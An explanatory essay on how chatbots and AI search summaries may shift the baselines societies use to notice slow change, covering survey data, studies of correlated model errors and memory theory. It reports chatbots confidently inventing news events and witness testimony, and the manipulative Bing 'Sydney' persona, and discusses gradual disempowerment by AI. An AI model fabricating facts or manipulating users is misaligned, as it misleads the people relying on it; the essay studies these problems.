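# How AI Systems That Summarize News and Answer Questions May Shift What Societies Remember as Normal

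## What a baseline is and how AI came to stand between people and the record

A baseline is the past state against which people or institutions judge whether something has changed. Suppose someone who has lived in the same town for fifteen years asks a chatbot whether burglary there is worse than it used to be. The answer depends on a past value (how many burglaries the town had in some earlier year), a present value, and a way of comparing the two. "Used to be" could mean last year or 1995, and the count could come from police files or a survey of households. If the town has grown by a third, a raw count will make it look more dangerous than a rate per thousand homes would. And if the police changed what they log as a burglary halfway through the period, the recorded figures may jump even though the actual number of burglaries stayed the same.

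A faulty comparison is easy to miss because both numbers can be right. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports an estimate by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that British adults spend 72 minutes a day on news, up 18% from 61 minutes a year earlier. Ofcom changed its survey between the two estimates. Its *News Report 2026* explains that the new version takes a broader view of what counts as news, asks about the past month instead of "nowadays", and reaches more people online. These changes raised reported news use on every platform, and Ofcom advises caution in comparing the years. A chatbot that found both figures could quote them accurately and still draw the unsupported conclusion that Britons now spend more time on news.

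People once took such questions to a newspaper, a library, a search engine or an older neighbour. Many now rely on AI mediation, in which an AI system selects, summarizes, translates or answers from the sources for them. One argument is that AI mediation shifts the baselines a society would use to notice slow change, and that this shift is hard to see from inside the society. Some scholars of collective memory (what members of a group share and treat as their past) reply that societies have always remembered through whatever media they had. A more hopeful competing view is that dated records will survive and AI will make them easier to check.

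### Shifting baseline syndrome

The worry about shifting baselines began in fisheries science with a one-page essay by the biologist Daniel Pauly, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, published in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* in 1995. Pauly recalls in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that the editor needed something to fill the page after another contributor failed to deliver.

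Pauly argued that fisheries scientists take as normal the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers, and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Suppose a stock shrinks by 30% in each of three generations. Each generation reports a 30% loss, but only about 34% of the original fish remain (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the total loss is about 66%. Every count is accurate, and the error comes entirely from the starting point. It carries over into policy, because a recovery target based on a recent baseline will be too low.

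Pauly's remedy was to take old evidence seriously, including anecdotes. He considered one anecdote as factual as a temperature reading. It came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden.

In 2018 the ecologists Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston reviewed the idea in *Shifting baseline syndrome* and widened it from fish to the natural environment. They describe a gradual change in what people accept as normal in nature, caused by a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of past conditions. The consequences they list include a growing tolerance of damage and lower expectations of what is worth restoring. The idea also applies fairly well to rents, crime or public manners. But while the syndrome makes people underestimate long declines, social memory can also make them see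 declines that never happened, as when someone remembers a safer childhood than the records show.

This has two causes. One is a lack of experience. A person born in 1990, for example, never saw the sea, the high street or the price of bread in 1960. The other is a lack of information, because nobody wrote the past state down, the record has been lost, or the record exists but never reaches the person who needs it. Only the lack of information can be remedied, and only where a record survives. A record here means a dated trace of a past state, kept in its original form, such as a news page or a statistical series.

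AI mainly affects the lack of information, since no chatbot can give a 25-year-old a memory of the North Sea in 1960. It can show them a catch figure from that year, which most would not otherwise have had. But it can also give a wrong figure, or start the story in 1990 because most of the text available to it does. Experience still matters as a check, because a retired fisherman may notice that an answer starts too late when his grandchildren probably wouldn't.

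### How a chatbot answers a question about the past

Today's chatbots run on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The finished weights hold patterns from the text. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, but no one can look up a given page and date in the weights as they could in an archive.

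A model working from training alone generates the words that its learned patterns make likely, without looking anything up. Its answer will usually be right when thousands of pages repeat a fact, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell. But if only two pages ever printed the number of burglaries in one town in 2011, the model may produce a number that is only plausible. The patterns also mix periods, so a claim about the 1970s may reflect newspapers of the time or much later writing about the decade, and the wording may not show which.

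Training also stops at a cutoff date, after which the developer added no new information. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories dated between January 2024 and February 2026 and, with web search off, asked what they knew about each. For stories from before a model's cutoff, 76% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge. For later stories, only 11% of the answers from the cheaper models and 7% of those from the flagship models were accurate. When asked about these later stories, Claude typically replied that it did not know, while ChatGPT and Grok often produced confident accounts of events that could not have been in their training text. In one invented answer, the Bank of Canada held interest rates when it had actually cut them.

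When a question is about change, the training cutoff mostly makes the present value less reliable. Without search, "now" means the last months before training stopped, which may be a year or more ago. Someone who asked whether borrowing had become cheaper and got the answer about the Bank of Canada would have had a sound past value but the wrong trend.

Retrieval deals with part of this problem. Many chatbots can search the web, and the summaries at the top of search results work in much the same way. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, collects pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages, but its training still shapes how it reads them and what it adds. A single sentence can therefore combine a current value from a page published this morning with a past value from patterns in the model's weights.

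Material from the record is selected, compressed and reworded before it reaches the reader, and each step can change a baseline. Selection begins with the text that developers can collect. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a media scholar, cites figures from the company Buzzstream showing that 79% of top news sites block the bots that gather training text and 71% block those that fetch pages for answers. Nielsen expects public relations material to fill some of the gap, since its makers want AI systems to use it. Selection happens again when someone asks a question, as the search ranks some pages above others and the system keeps a few passages from each. A search for "burglary rise" will bring up a different account of the past than a search for "burglary since 1995".

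Next, the system compresses the source. A statistical bulletin may give a figure for one police district, for the year to March, with a note that the definition changed in 2014. A three-sentence answer has little room for these details, which are needed to make a valid comparison. Rewording then turns "recorded offences rose 4%" into "crime is up", which is a broader claim. The model can also add statements that no source supports, a well-known weakness that *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) links to the effort to produce fluent and plausible responses.

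A reader who wants to recheck the baseline needs to know where it came from, and the answers often leave that out. In the test without search, Bridgman and Owen found that 92% of the answers that showed knowledge of a story gave no source. With search on, they asked about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When they asked for sources directly, that share rose to between 74% and 97%, depending on the model. They call the gap a design choice, and if they are right, companies could close much of it without better models.

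### How many people get answers this way

Deliberate use of chatbots for news is still modest. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, surveys nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly Digital News Report. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025. The share ranges from 4% in the UK to 14% in South Korea. In the US it stayed at 6%, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026). Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and use is higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%).

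In the same chapter, 42% of these users say they ask chatbots follow-up questions, the most common answer, while 35% say they get the latest news and 34% ask for summaries. Follow-up questions can easily bring in a baseline. For example, a person who reads that rents have risen might ask whether they were always this high.

Such a person may not think of this as getting news, so a second survey matters more here. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, published in October, covers nine countries: Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. *AI is becoming an information gateway*, by the report's co-author Simon (2026), reports that 51% of people in the six countries with earlier data now use standalone AI systems every week. In the week before the survey, 38% had used AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Only 9%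 had used it for news. The burglary question would probably count as information, so 38% is a better guide than 9% to how widely AI could affect people's sense of the past, though it is surely too high because it includes questions unrelated to change over time. About 18% had used AI specifically to answer factual questions.

Of the people who used AI for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. But Simon found that 64% chose speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said they used it because it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

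Ofcom found that 21% of UK adults had used AI tools for news, while the Reuters Institute found 4%, but the surveys measured different things. Ofcom asked about the past month and encouraged people to count news they had merely come across. The Reuters Institute asked about weekly use of standalone chatbots, in January and February. Ponsford notes that Ofcom was asking about AI for the first time, so it has no earlier figure of its own. Combining the 4% and the 21% in one series would show a sharp rise in AI use that neither survey found.

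Many more people see AI answers that they never asked for. Across the nine countries, 57% had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week, mostly through search engines. In notes on the same report, Giglietto (2026) writes that 49% had come across an AI feature on a news site or app. According to an August Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and another 9% are not sure how often they see them. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%. Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, that people may notice them more, or both.

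Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to ask an AI system and may have a view about how far to believe it. But when someone types the burglary question into a search engine, an AI summary appears unasked, above the links to police figures and local papers. Google doesn't show its summaries, called AI Overviews, for most searches about breaking news, where original reporting appears instead. However, the Reuters Institute found that in the UK they do appear on searches for the context around a news story, and a question about whether something is worse than it used to be is usually that kind of search.

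## The view that AI mediation hides the drift it causes

A misleading AI summary about burglary does little harm if the reader can still check it against a neighbour's memory, an old newspaper or the police figures. The check is worth less if the neighbour, the journalist and the police analyst have all been relying on similar AI systems. The argument that this could hide slow change has five premises:

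1. People and institutions judge whether something has changed by comparing it with a baseline.
2. They increasingly reach that baseline through AI systems.
3. What those systems report about the past departs from the record in a consistent direction.
4. People remember what the systems report, and write it into new records.
5. The tools that researchers and officials use to look for drift rely on the same systems.

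On this view, societies detect less drift (slow change in one direction) than actually occurs. This applies to drift from any cause, but drift caused by AI is the most troubling case, because the same systems would be changing a society and blurring the comparison that could reveal the change.

No single text makes the whole argument. Pauly supplied the first premise, and Soga and Gaston widened it. A geographer writing on environmental memory has since linked AI to shifting baseline syndrome. The geographer suggests that people learn what the meadows or fish stocks used to be like through stories and media, so if AI distorts these, the next generation starts from a worse baseline. Generated images might show Greenland's glaciers as stable, or show the past as so catastrophic that the present looks good. The geographer calls this reasoning speculative.

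*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the clearest account of a change that conceals itself. It builds on Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who argue that AI could gradually disempower people through the economy, the state and culture. In culture, they worry that AI will alter which ideas and habits spread, and produce new ones faster than societies can learn to resist the harmful ones. Sahoo adds what the paper calls the reflexivity problem, which is that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. People notice when they can't find work, but if AI slowly changed their preferences, they would want different things and might never feel a loss that would make them resist.

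The reflexivity problem is mainly about values, whereas the five premises are mainly about facts. People could learn from an archive that council meetings used to be more polite and still not mind the change, so the problem would remain even if every record survived. Sahoo also makes concealment part of the definition of memetic capture, which covers only cases where people can no longer recognise what has happened. The definition describes a possible danger and leaves open whether any real case fits it.

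### A worked example

Suppose an index of courtesy in a town's council debates stands at 100 in 2030 and falls by one point a year, to 80 in 2050. That year, a resident asks a chatbot what the debates were like twenty years earlier. Because the chatbot draws mostly on recent text, its answer describes debates that would score 90, halfway between the real past and the present. The council also scores its transcripts with an AI tool whose upward error grows by half a point a year. By 2050 the tool scores debates 10 points too high, so it rates the current ones at 90 as well. The resident compares the two and sees no change.

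| What the resident compares | 2030 | 2050 | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Chatbot's past, accurate present | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Accurate past, tool's present | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Chatbot's past, tool's present | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Old and new transcripts, both scored with the 2050 tool | 110 | 90 | 20 |

Each error hides half of the fall. In general, if the chatbot moves the past a fraction *w* of the way towards the present and the tool gains *d* points a year, a true fall of *F* points over *T* years appears as *F*(1 − *w*) − *dT*. In this example, the apparent fall is 20 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 20, which is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen. If the tool gained three-quarters of a point a year, the resident would see an improvement of 5 points. If it lost half a point a year, the two errors would cancel out and the resident would see the correct fall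 by luck.

Suppose the county archive kept the 2030 transcripts and the scores that trained readers gave them at the time. The old score of 100 is enough to show a decline, because even the faulty tool gives present debates only 90. The old transcripts also make it possible to estimate the tool's error. When someone runs the 2050 tool on them, it scores them at 110, 10 points higher than the readers did. If it also scores present debates 10 points too high, their true score is 80 and the true decline is 20 points.

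This works only if the record is independent. If a clerk had replaced the old scores with the chatbot's account, the archive would also show 90.

### Errors that change with the date

The last row of the table points to a gap in the third premise. The 2050 tool overstates both sets of debates by 10 points but still gets the fall right, because equal errors at both dates cancel out. An error hides a change only if it differs between past and present in a way that makes them look more alike.

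Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, found that models' errors do vary with the date of the source. They gave six models from six companies the same 702 quotations about the weather, mostly from German chronicles, newspapers and official records written between 1500 and 2000. Each model rated the month's temperature from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm), and the researchers compared the ratings with an index compiled by climate historians. As the sources became more recent, all six models' ratings shifted warmer relative to the index, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Gemini's ratings were about 0.3 points too cold for the 1500s and one point too warm for 1900–1949.

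Creanga and Dinu then removed years and calendar markers from the quotations and ran four of the models again, but the trend barely changed. They suspect that the models apply a present-day assumption about the climate, whatever the date of the source. The effect is small and unsteady. The year explains only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors, and after 1950 the warm bias weakened in five models and Claude's ratings shifted to a clear cold bias.

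Six separately developed models erred with the same trend, which is good evidence of a consistent departure from the record. But the error runs in the wrong direction to support the argument. A historian who relied on these ratings would see more warming over the five centuries than the expert index shows, so the error could hide only a cooling.

A pull towards the middle would hide change better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports such a pull in a different kind of task, in which 15 open models gave rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Measured in powers of ten, their estimates rose on average only about half to four-fifths as much as the true values. If the same pull affected estimates for two dates in one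 series, a tenfold fall between them would look like a three- to sixfold fall. The experiment didn't compare dates, though, and the models were fairly small.

Some errors about the past are much less regular. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports that models changed their stance on historical statements when the question format changed, and even between identical runs. Errors that vary from run to run can't push a whole society in one direction. However, the answers also differed predictably between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian. Someone who always asks in Hungarian would get the same bias each time, with no answers in other languages to compare it against.

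### Why asking many times may not help

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask again, or ask several chatbots, and average the answers. This works well for random errors. Suppose 100 residents each ask about the 2030 debates, and the answers they get typically miss the true value of 100 by 10 points, some too high and others too low. The average typically misses by about 1 point, because the high and low errors offset one another and the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

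But if the answers scatter around 90 instead, the average gets closer to 90 as more residents ask, and the town becomes more confident in the wrong number. Because the error is systematic, meaning it leans the same way each time, averaging does not remove it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič put the point in a formula. For *N* independent answers from one model, the average has an expected squared error of

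μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*

where μ is the model's overall bias, *A* is how much its typical error varies from question to question, and *B* is the scatter among its answers to the same question. More answers reduce only the last term. In 2.5 million answers to 529 questions, that term turned out to be minor, with the question-level part accounting for about 91% of the variation in error for the median model.

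The gains from averaging were correspondingly small. Averaging a team of thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been unbiased and independent. Using different models also helped little, because their errors on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed the common pull towards the middle. When models saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within teams fell by 93%, but the question-level error barely changed.

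The same thing happens with questions that have fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes still tend to coincide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines how three frontier models from different companies judged the quality of AI answers. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

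People make shared mistakes too. A whole street may misremember the 1970s as safer than they were, so neighbours aren't independent witnesses either. It is more useful to compare how much chatbots' errors overlap with people's. A town that consults chatbots, neighbours and old newspapers has some protection as long as these sources don't all err in the same direction, but it loses that protection if the neighbours and the newspapers start repeating the chatbots.

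### How an error could enter the record

Suppose a local reporter puts the chatbot's figure of 90 in an article, and search systems later find the article more easily than the original transcripts. If the next answer again lands halfway between its source and the present value of 80, it gives the past as 85, and an answer based on that one gives 82.5. The apparent fall shrinks from 20 points to 10, then 5, then 2.5, although each answer stays fairly close to its source. As long as the transcripts are easy to find, however, any answer can start again from the original 100.

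*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) presents a formal model of this kind of feedback, in which AI systems retrain on social data that increasingly reflects their own past output. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans connect the idea to model collapse, the loss of accuracy observed in models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data. They warn that people may keep using and believing AI-generated material without noticing that it has got worse.

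Sahoo gives the real example of Sydney, an erratic, manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, so these accounts became possible training material. Researchers then found that they could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the pattern had spread through training data. The case makes it plausible that AI output ends up in later systems. But a personality can't be accurate or inaccurate, so the case can't show that an error about the past would grow as it passed from one system to the next.

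The effect on people is also uncertain. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of how AI applications represent Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, argues that generative AI is changing what people find out about the past and how they find it, but says the long-term consequences for individual and collective memory remain unclear.

### When the checking tools share the error

Social scientists now use language models and related methods to classify opinions, score texts and map how ideas are connected. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Guilbeault and colleagues point out that companies build chatbots and AI agents from the same technology, so the tools used to measure a culture are also changing it. Surveys are also at risk, because AI-generated respondents now often pass the standard quality checks.

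One half-joking proposal is an uncertainty principle for AI, under which the more precisely AI tools establish where a culture is, the less reliably they can forecast where it will go. This supports the idea that measurement and influence have become entangled, but it doesn't imply that drift will go undetected. Detecting drift means comparing two positions after the fact. If researchers measured a culture accurately in 2030 and again in 2050, they would see the change even if nobody had foreseen it, as long as changes in the models didn't spoil the comparison.

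The baseline that a monitoring tool uses can also shift. Sahoo proposes an index that divides the diversity of AI-generated culture by the diversity of human culture, capped at 1. If human culture scores 4 and AI output scores 3, the index is 0.75. If people then imitate AI until human culture also scores 3, the index rises to 1, even though AI output is no more diverse and human culture is less so. Sahoo acknowledges that the proposed minimum for this index assumes a stable human baseline and would need recalibrating if AI lowered that baseline. Recalibrating it would require knowing the earlier human score, which is 4 in this example.

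Having one model check another has a similar weakness, because their disagreements don't reveal the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true and false claims. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second does, the figure is 5%. In the worst results, 37% of the claims that both models endorsed were false. Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

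Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth, by asking models about a statement and its opposite. A model that labels both "debates are more courteous than in 2030" and "debates are no more courteous than in 2030" as true must be wrong about one of them. But a model that labels the false statement true and the true one false is consistent, so this test can't distinguish it from a model that is right.

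Getting past that limit requires evidence from outside the models, and that evidence must not share their biases. Researchers often correct AI judges against a reference set of trusted answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases, the correction is "silently wrong". The paper offers a way to estimate this shared bias, but every real panel in its tests failed the method's required preliminary check.

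Creanga and Dinu had a better reference, an expert index based on established methods in historical climatology. Comparing Gemini's ratings with the index exposed an error that a simpler check could have missed. The ratings correlated with the index about as well as those of the best word-counting method, but their average error was nearly twice as large.

### Harder to detect, or impossible?

In the weak version of the argument, AI mediation makes slow change harder to detect, so people notice it later. In the strong version, they can't detect it at all.

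Suppose the council in the example will act once debates seem 10 points less courteous than in 2030. With accurate figures, it acts in 2040. If the scoring tool is sound but chatbots report the 2030 level as halfway between its true value and the present one, debates seem to worsen by only half a point a year, and the council acts in 2050. Two smaller errors can together cause the same ten-year delay, for example if chatbots move the 2030 level a quarter of the way towards the present one and the tool overscores debates by a further quarter of a point each year. The errors would stop the council from ever acting only if they cancelled the whole fall every year, and even then someone could open the archive.

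| Premise | What later detection needs | What impossible detection needs |
|---|---|---|
| People judge change against a baseline | The premise as it stands | The premise as it stands |
| They reach the baseline through AI | Many people do so, much of the time | Everyone does, with no usable record or memory outside AI |
| AI errs in a consistent direction | Errors hide part of the change | Errors hide all of it |
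| AI output enters memory and records | Not essential, but makes the delay longer | It displaces the originals |
| Checking tools rely on the same systems | Not essential, but delays institutions too | Every tool does, and shares the error |

The weak version can be true even where good records survive, because records help only if people consult them. People in Simon's survey chose AI for speed and ease far more often than for reliability, so many may well accept the chatbot's figure of 90 and never visit the archive. The requirement that errors tend to shrink changes is more doubtful, because the clearest evidence of date-dependent error, from Creanga and Dinu, is of errors that would make warming look larger. If AI errors shrink some changes and inflate others, the result is a mixture of missed drift and false alarms.

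The strong version requires much more to be true, and a single trusted record can refute it. Even writers who fear self-concealing change propose ways to detect it. Sahoo argues that regulators could catch cultural drift within a fixed review period if their measurements were accurate, and Guilbeault and colleagues see better measurement as the way to diagnose cultural change as it happens. The strong version is also open to the objection that nobody could test it, since any drift researchers detected would count against it.

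The view could still hold for small matters. If nobody had kept the 2030 transcripts and nobody at the 2050 meetings had been there twenty years earlier, the town would have no way to find out how courteous its meetings used to be. *The Epistemic Suite* (2025), which proposes a detector for gradual shifts in the meaning of words, acknowledges that its findings must remain provisional where archives are missing. Such a gap could arise without AI, but a chatbot could make it harder to notice by giving a plausible figure of 90 where a local historian would have said that nobody knows.

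## The view from memory studies that collective memory depends on its media

Many scholars of collective memory doubt that people ever had fairly direct access to the past. The argument about hidden drift depends on their having had it before AI systems. When a resident asks a neighbour about the 2030 council debates, years of retelling, and probably the local paper, have already shaped the neighbour's account. On this view, memory has always been mediated, and the useful question is how AI differs as a medium from talk, print, television and search engines.

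### Memory in groups

The idea goes back to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945), a student of Henri Bergson and Émile Durkheim, according to *Memory in Culture* (Erll, 2011). In 1925 Halbwachs introduced the terms "collective memory" and "social frame". He argued that people can find and place their own memories only with the help of frames they share with others. *Transformations between History and Memory* (Aleida Assmann, 2008) describes a frame as a structure of shared concerns, values, experiences and stories, which may belong to a family, neighbourhood, generation or nation. For example, a retired councillor might date a row over parking by who was mayor at the time, and think of it as rude because colleagues have called it rude ever since.

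Frames also let people "remember" things they never saw. Assmann cites the novelist Margaret Atwood's example of a man in rural Ontario who pointed out the barn where "we" hid the women and children during a Fenian invasion some sixty years before he was born.

The critic Susan Sontag objected that all memory is individual and dies with the person who has it. She thought that what people call collective memory is a decision that something matters and that the story goes a certain way. Assmann accepts that groups have nothing like a brain, but replies that they make a memory for themselves out of texts, images, ceremonies and monuments, so a collective memory is "necessarily a mediated memory". The two disagree about whether to call this memory, but on both accounts someone chooses the contents and some medium carries them.

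### Living talk and lasting records

Jan Assmann (2008), in *Communicative and Cultural Memory*, divides Halbwachs's concept of collective memory in two. Communicative memory is passed on in everyday conversation, without specialists, and reaches back 80 to 100 years, the span of three or four generations who know one another. Cultural memory consists of texts, rites, monuments and the institutions that maintain them, and trained people such as priests and teachers pass it on. It can reach back thousands of years, but it preserves only fixed points and loses most of what lies between them.

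The anthropologist Jan Vansina found that people in African oral societies knew a great deal about the last three generations and about the origins of the world and the tribe. For the period in between, they had either nothing or one or two names, given with great hesitation. Vansina called this the floating gap, because it moves forward as generations pass. Assmann adds that in literate societies, the dates in schoolbooks and on monuments take the place of the origin stories.

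Shifting baseline syndrome fits this scheme, since fishermen stop talking about a fish stock that nobody living has seen. A chatbot could make the most difference in the gap. If it finds the council minutes of 1894, the town gains a baseline that no living resident could have supplied, but a plausible invented answer would leave the gap in place and make it harder to notice.

Assmann also separates memory from knowledge. Memory is knowledge that a group ties to its own identity, and it stays local and particular, whereas other knowledge tends towards general and standard forms. Memory therefore includes "we never used to lock our doors" but not the burglary rate for 1995. People use both to judge what is normal, so a theory of collective memory covers only some of the baselines in dispute.

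### Canon and archive

*Canon and Archive* (Erll, Nünning and Assmann, 2010) sets out Aleida Assmann's distinction between two parts of cultural memory. The canon is a small selection of texts, artworks and events that a society keeps repeating and admiring. The archive holds material that most people never look at but professionals preserve because it may be of interest. Purely oral cultures have no archive, because whatever people stop performing disappears.

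When a chatbot searches, it takes a passage from the archive and briefly uses it in an answer for one person. The passage remains in the archive rather than joining the canon, because nobody has taught or exhibited it. A model that answers from training alone tends to repeat what thousands of pages already repeat, which favours the canon. A figure that the model invents comes from neither the archive nor the canon, because no stored document supports it.

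An AI answer that a million people receive has the reach of a canon, but without the public argument that goes into choosing a syllabus or putting up a statue. Parents can read a school's history textbook and complain about it, but they can't read all the answers a chatbot gives to other people's children.

Material can already drop out of use while it is still online if search engines stop listing it. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (Vilella and Ruffo, 2025) describes what happens when a search engine removes a page from its index at someone's request. European law has recognised a right to request this since a 2014 case against Google. A search engine typically keeps an inverted index, which lists the pages where each word occurs. De-indexing takes a page off those lists but leaves it on its original site. Anyone with the address can still open it, but a chatbot that relies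 on the same index won't find it.

Archives are selective too. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on *public memory* quotes scholars who say that archivists decide what later generations will receive, and that the record often leans towards the wealthy and powerful. This weakens any contrast between a pure record and an impure AI answer, but archives still differ from AI answers in one practical way. The 2030 transcripts may omit whatever the clerk thought unimportant, but every reader finds the same omissions and can point them out to others.

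### How attention fades

In 2019, researchers turned the division between communicative and cultural memory into a mathematical model and tested it on large collections of data. They counted new citations to 485,105 physics papers and about 1.7 million US patents. They also measured online attention to songs, films and athletes of different ages, for example through plays on Spotify and views on Wikipedia. Because fame attracts more fame, they compared items with similar levels of success. The model gives the attention an item receives *t* years after it appears:

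S(t) = N × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)] / (p + r − q)

N is the initial attention. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) describes p as the rate at which people forget what they only talk about, r as the rate at which talk passes into cultural memory, and q as the rate at which cultural memory fades. In this model, attention drops steeply while the conversation dies down, then declines slowly while people keep consulting the records.

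With p = 0.75, q = 0.05 and r = 0.10, an item that starts with 100 units of attention has 49 after one year and 11 after five. Those 11 units take about another eleven and a half years to halve. If nothing passed into records, only about 2 units would remain after five years and almost none after ten.

This curve generally fitted the data better than the two simpler curves earlier researchers had used. The communicative phase lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for the athletes' biographies. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) applies a similar split to people who had recently died. The communicative part fell below the cultural part after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that the yearly model doesn't suit such day-to-day changes.

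The "communicative" phase can last two weeks, six years or, in Jan Assmann's account, eighty years. These numbers measure different things, and a curve with two phases doesn't prove that talk causes the first phase and records cause the second. Attention also doesn't measure whether people have the facts right. People can keep listening to a song after everyone has forgotten what year it came out, and a baseline depends on the year.

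The model is still useful because AI's effects could appear as changes in its parameters. Automatic transcripts of meetings might raise r, since more talk would be recorded. Chatbots that bring up old material might lower q. However, a person who asks a chatbot about a tennis player of the 1980s may never open the Wikipedia page, so page views could show faster forgetting when people had only moved their questions elsewhere.

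### The conversational past

One scholar of media and war thinks generative AI changes memory more deeply than a shift in these rates would suggest. Older media decayed fairly predictably, as film faded and newspapers went out of circulation. AI systems assemble new accounts from the traces that billions of people have left online, and some of these accounts describe things nobody experienced. The scholar describes this as a past that never existed, and calls the resulting mixture of human and machine remembering a "third way of memory".

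Part of the change is that people can now put questions to recordings of witnesses. The Japanese broadcaster NHK recorded Yoshiko Kajimoto, at 91, answering 900 questions over five days. She was 14 and 2.3 kilometres from the centre of the explosion when the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. Visitors choose from 99 questions, and her recorded answer plays with a life-size image of her, so every word they hear is hers. A generative version could answer any question, but with sentences she never spoke, and visitors might be unable to tell which ones those were.

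The same scholar also finds hope in the work of a Barcelona studio that makes pictures of moments no one photographed. Carmen, aged 94, told the studio that when she was six, she and her mother used to look across from a rented balcony to the prison that held her father. The studio generated an image from her description, and she recognised a blurred version of it. The picture may help Carmen's family share her memory, but a historian can't use it to establish what the street looked like. If it circulated without its label, it could be mistaken for a record of the 1930s.

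The examples make the idea vivid, but they also show how loosely it is tied to measurement. In this account, AI overcomes forgetting, makes forgetting impossible and fills the past with inventions. All three may be happening, but the account includes no estimates of how often they occur and no description of a finding that would count against the idea.

### Do language models standardize the past?

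Taha Yasseri makes a more definite claim in *The Memory Machine* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Because language models generate probable sequences of words, Yasseri argues, they tend to reproduce the dominant account of an event and leave out minority ones. Their answers then become training text for later models, which narrows the range of accounts further. People who keep meeting the same account may mistake it for a consensus among independent sources, and those who remember things differently may then keep quiet because they think they are alone. Yasseri contrasts this with Wikipedia, whose editors argue in public and which has articles on both the September 11 attacks and the conspiracy theories about them.

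Aleida Assmann's work shows that the standardization of memory is much older than AI. Holocaust survivors remembered very different things, depending on whether they had been in the camps, in hiding or in exile. Their children and grandchildren, who learned from historians, films and public ceremonies, share a more uniform memory. National school textbooks also made memory more uniform across whole populations. A fair test of Yasseri's claim would therefore compare chatbots with textbooks and television, since these had already removed much of the variety found in first-hand accounts.

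The evidence so far suggests that AI systems produce several versions of the past. For *High-Risk Memories?*, researchers at the University of Bern asked Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and collected 666 answers. The questions covered the Holocaust and violence against Poles and Ukrainians, including the number of victims and who was responsible. Two coders compared the answers with reference answers drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts and noted any moral commentary.

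In the best combination of application and language, about half of the answers fully agreed with the reference. The share was around 30% or less for Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian. Accuracy was highest on general questions about the Holocaust, where roughly 70% of Bard's and ChatGPT's answers in English were accurate. It was lowest on questions about atrocities against Ukrainians, and ChatGPT got none of these fully right in Ukrainian. More than half of the prompts to Bard produced invented material, ranging from wrong dates to testimony from witnesses who never existed.

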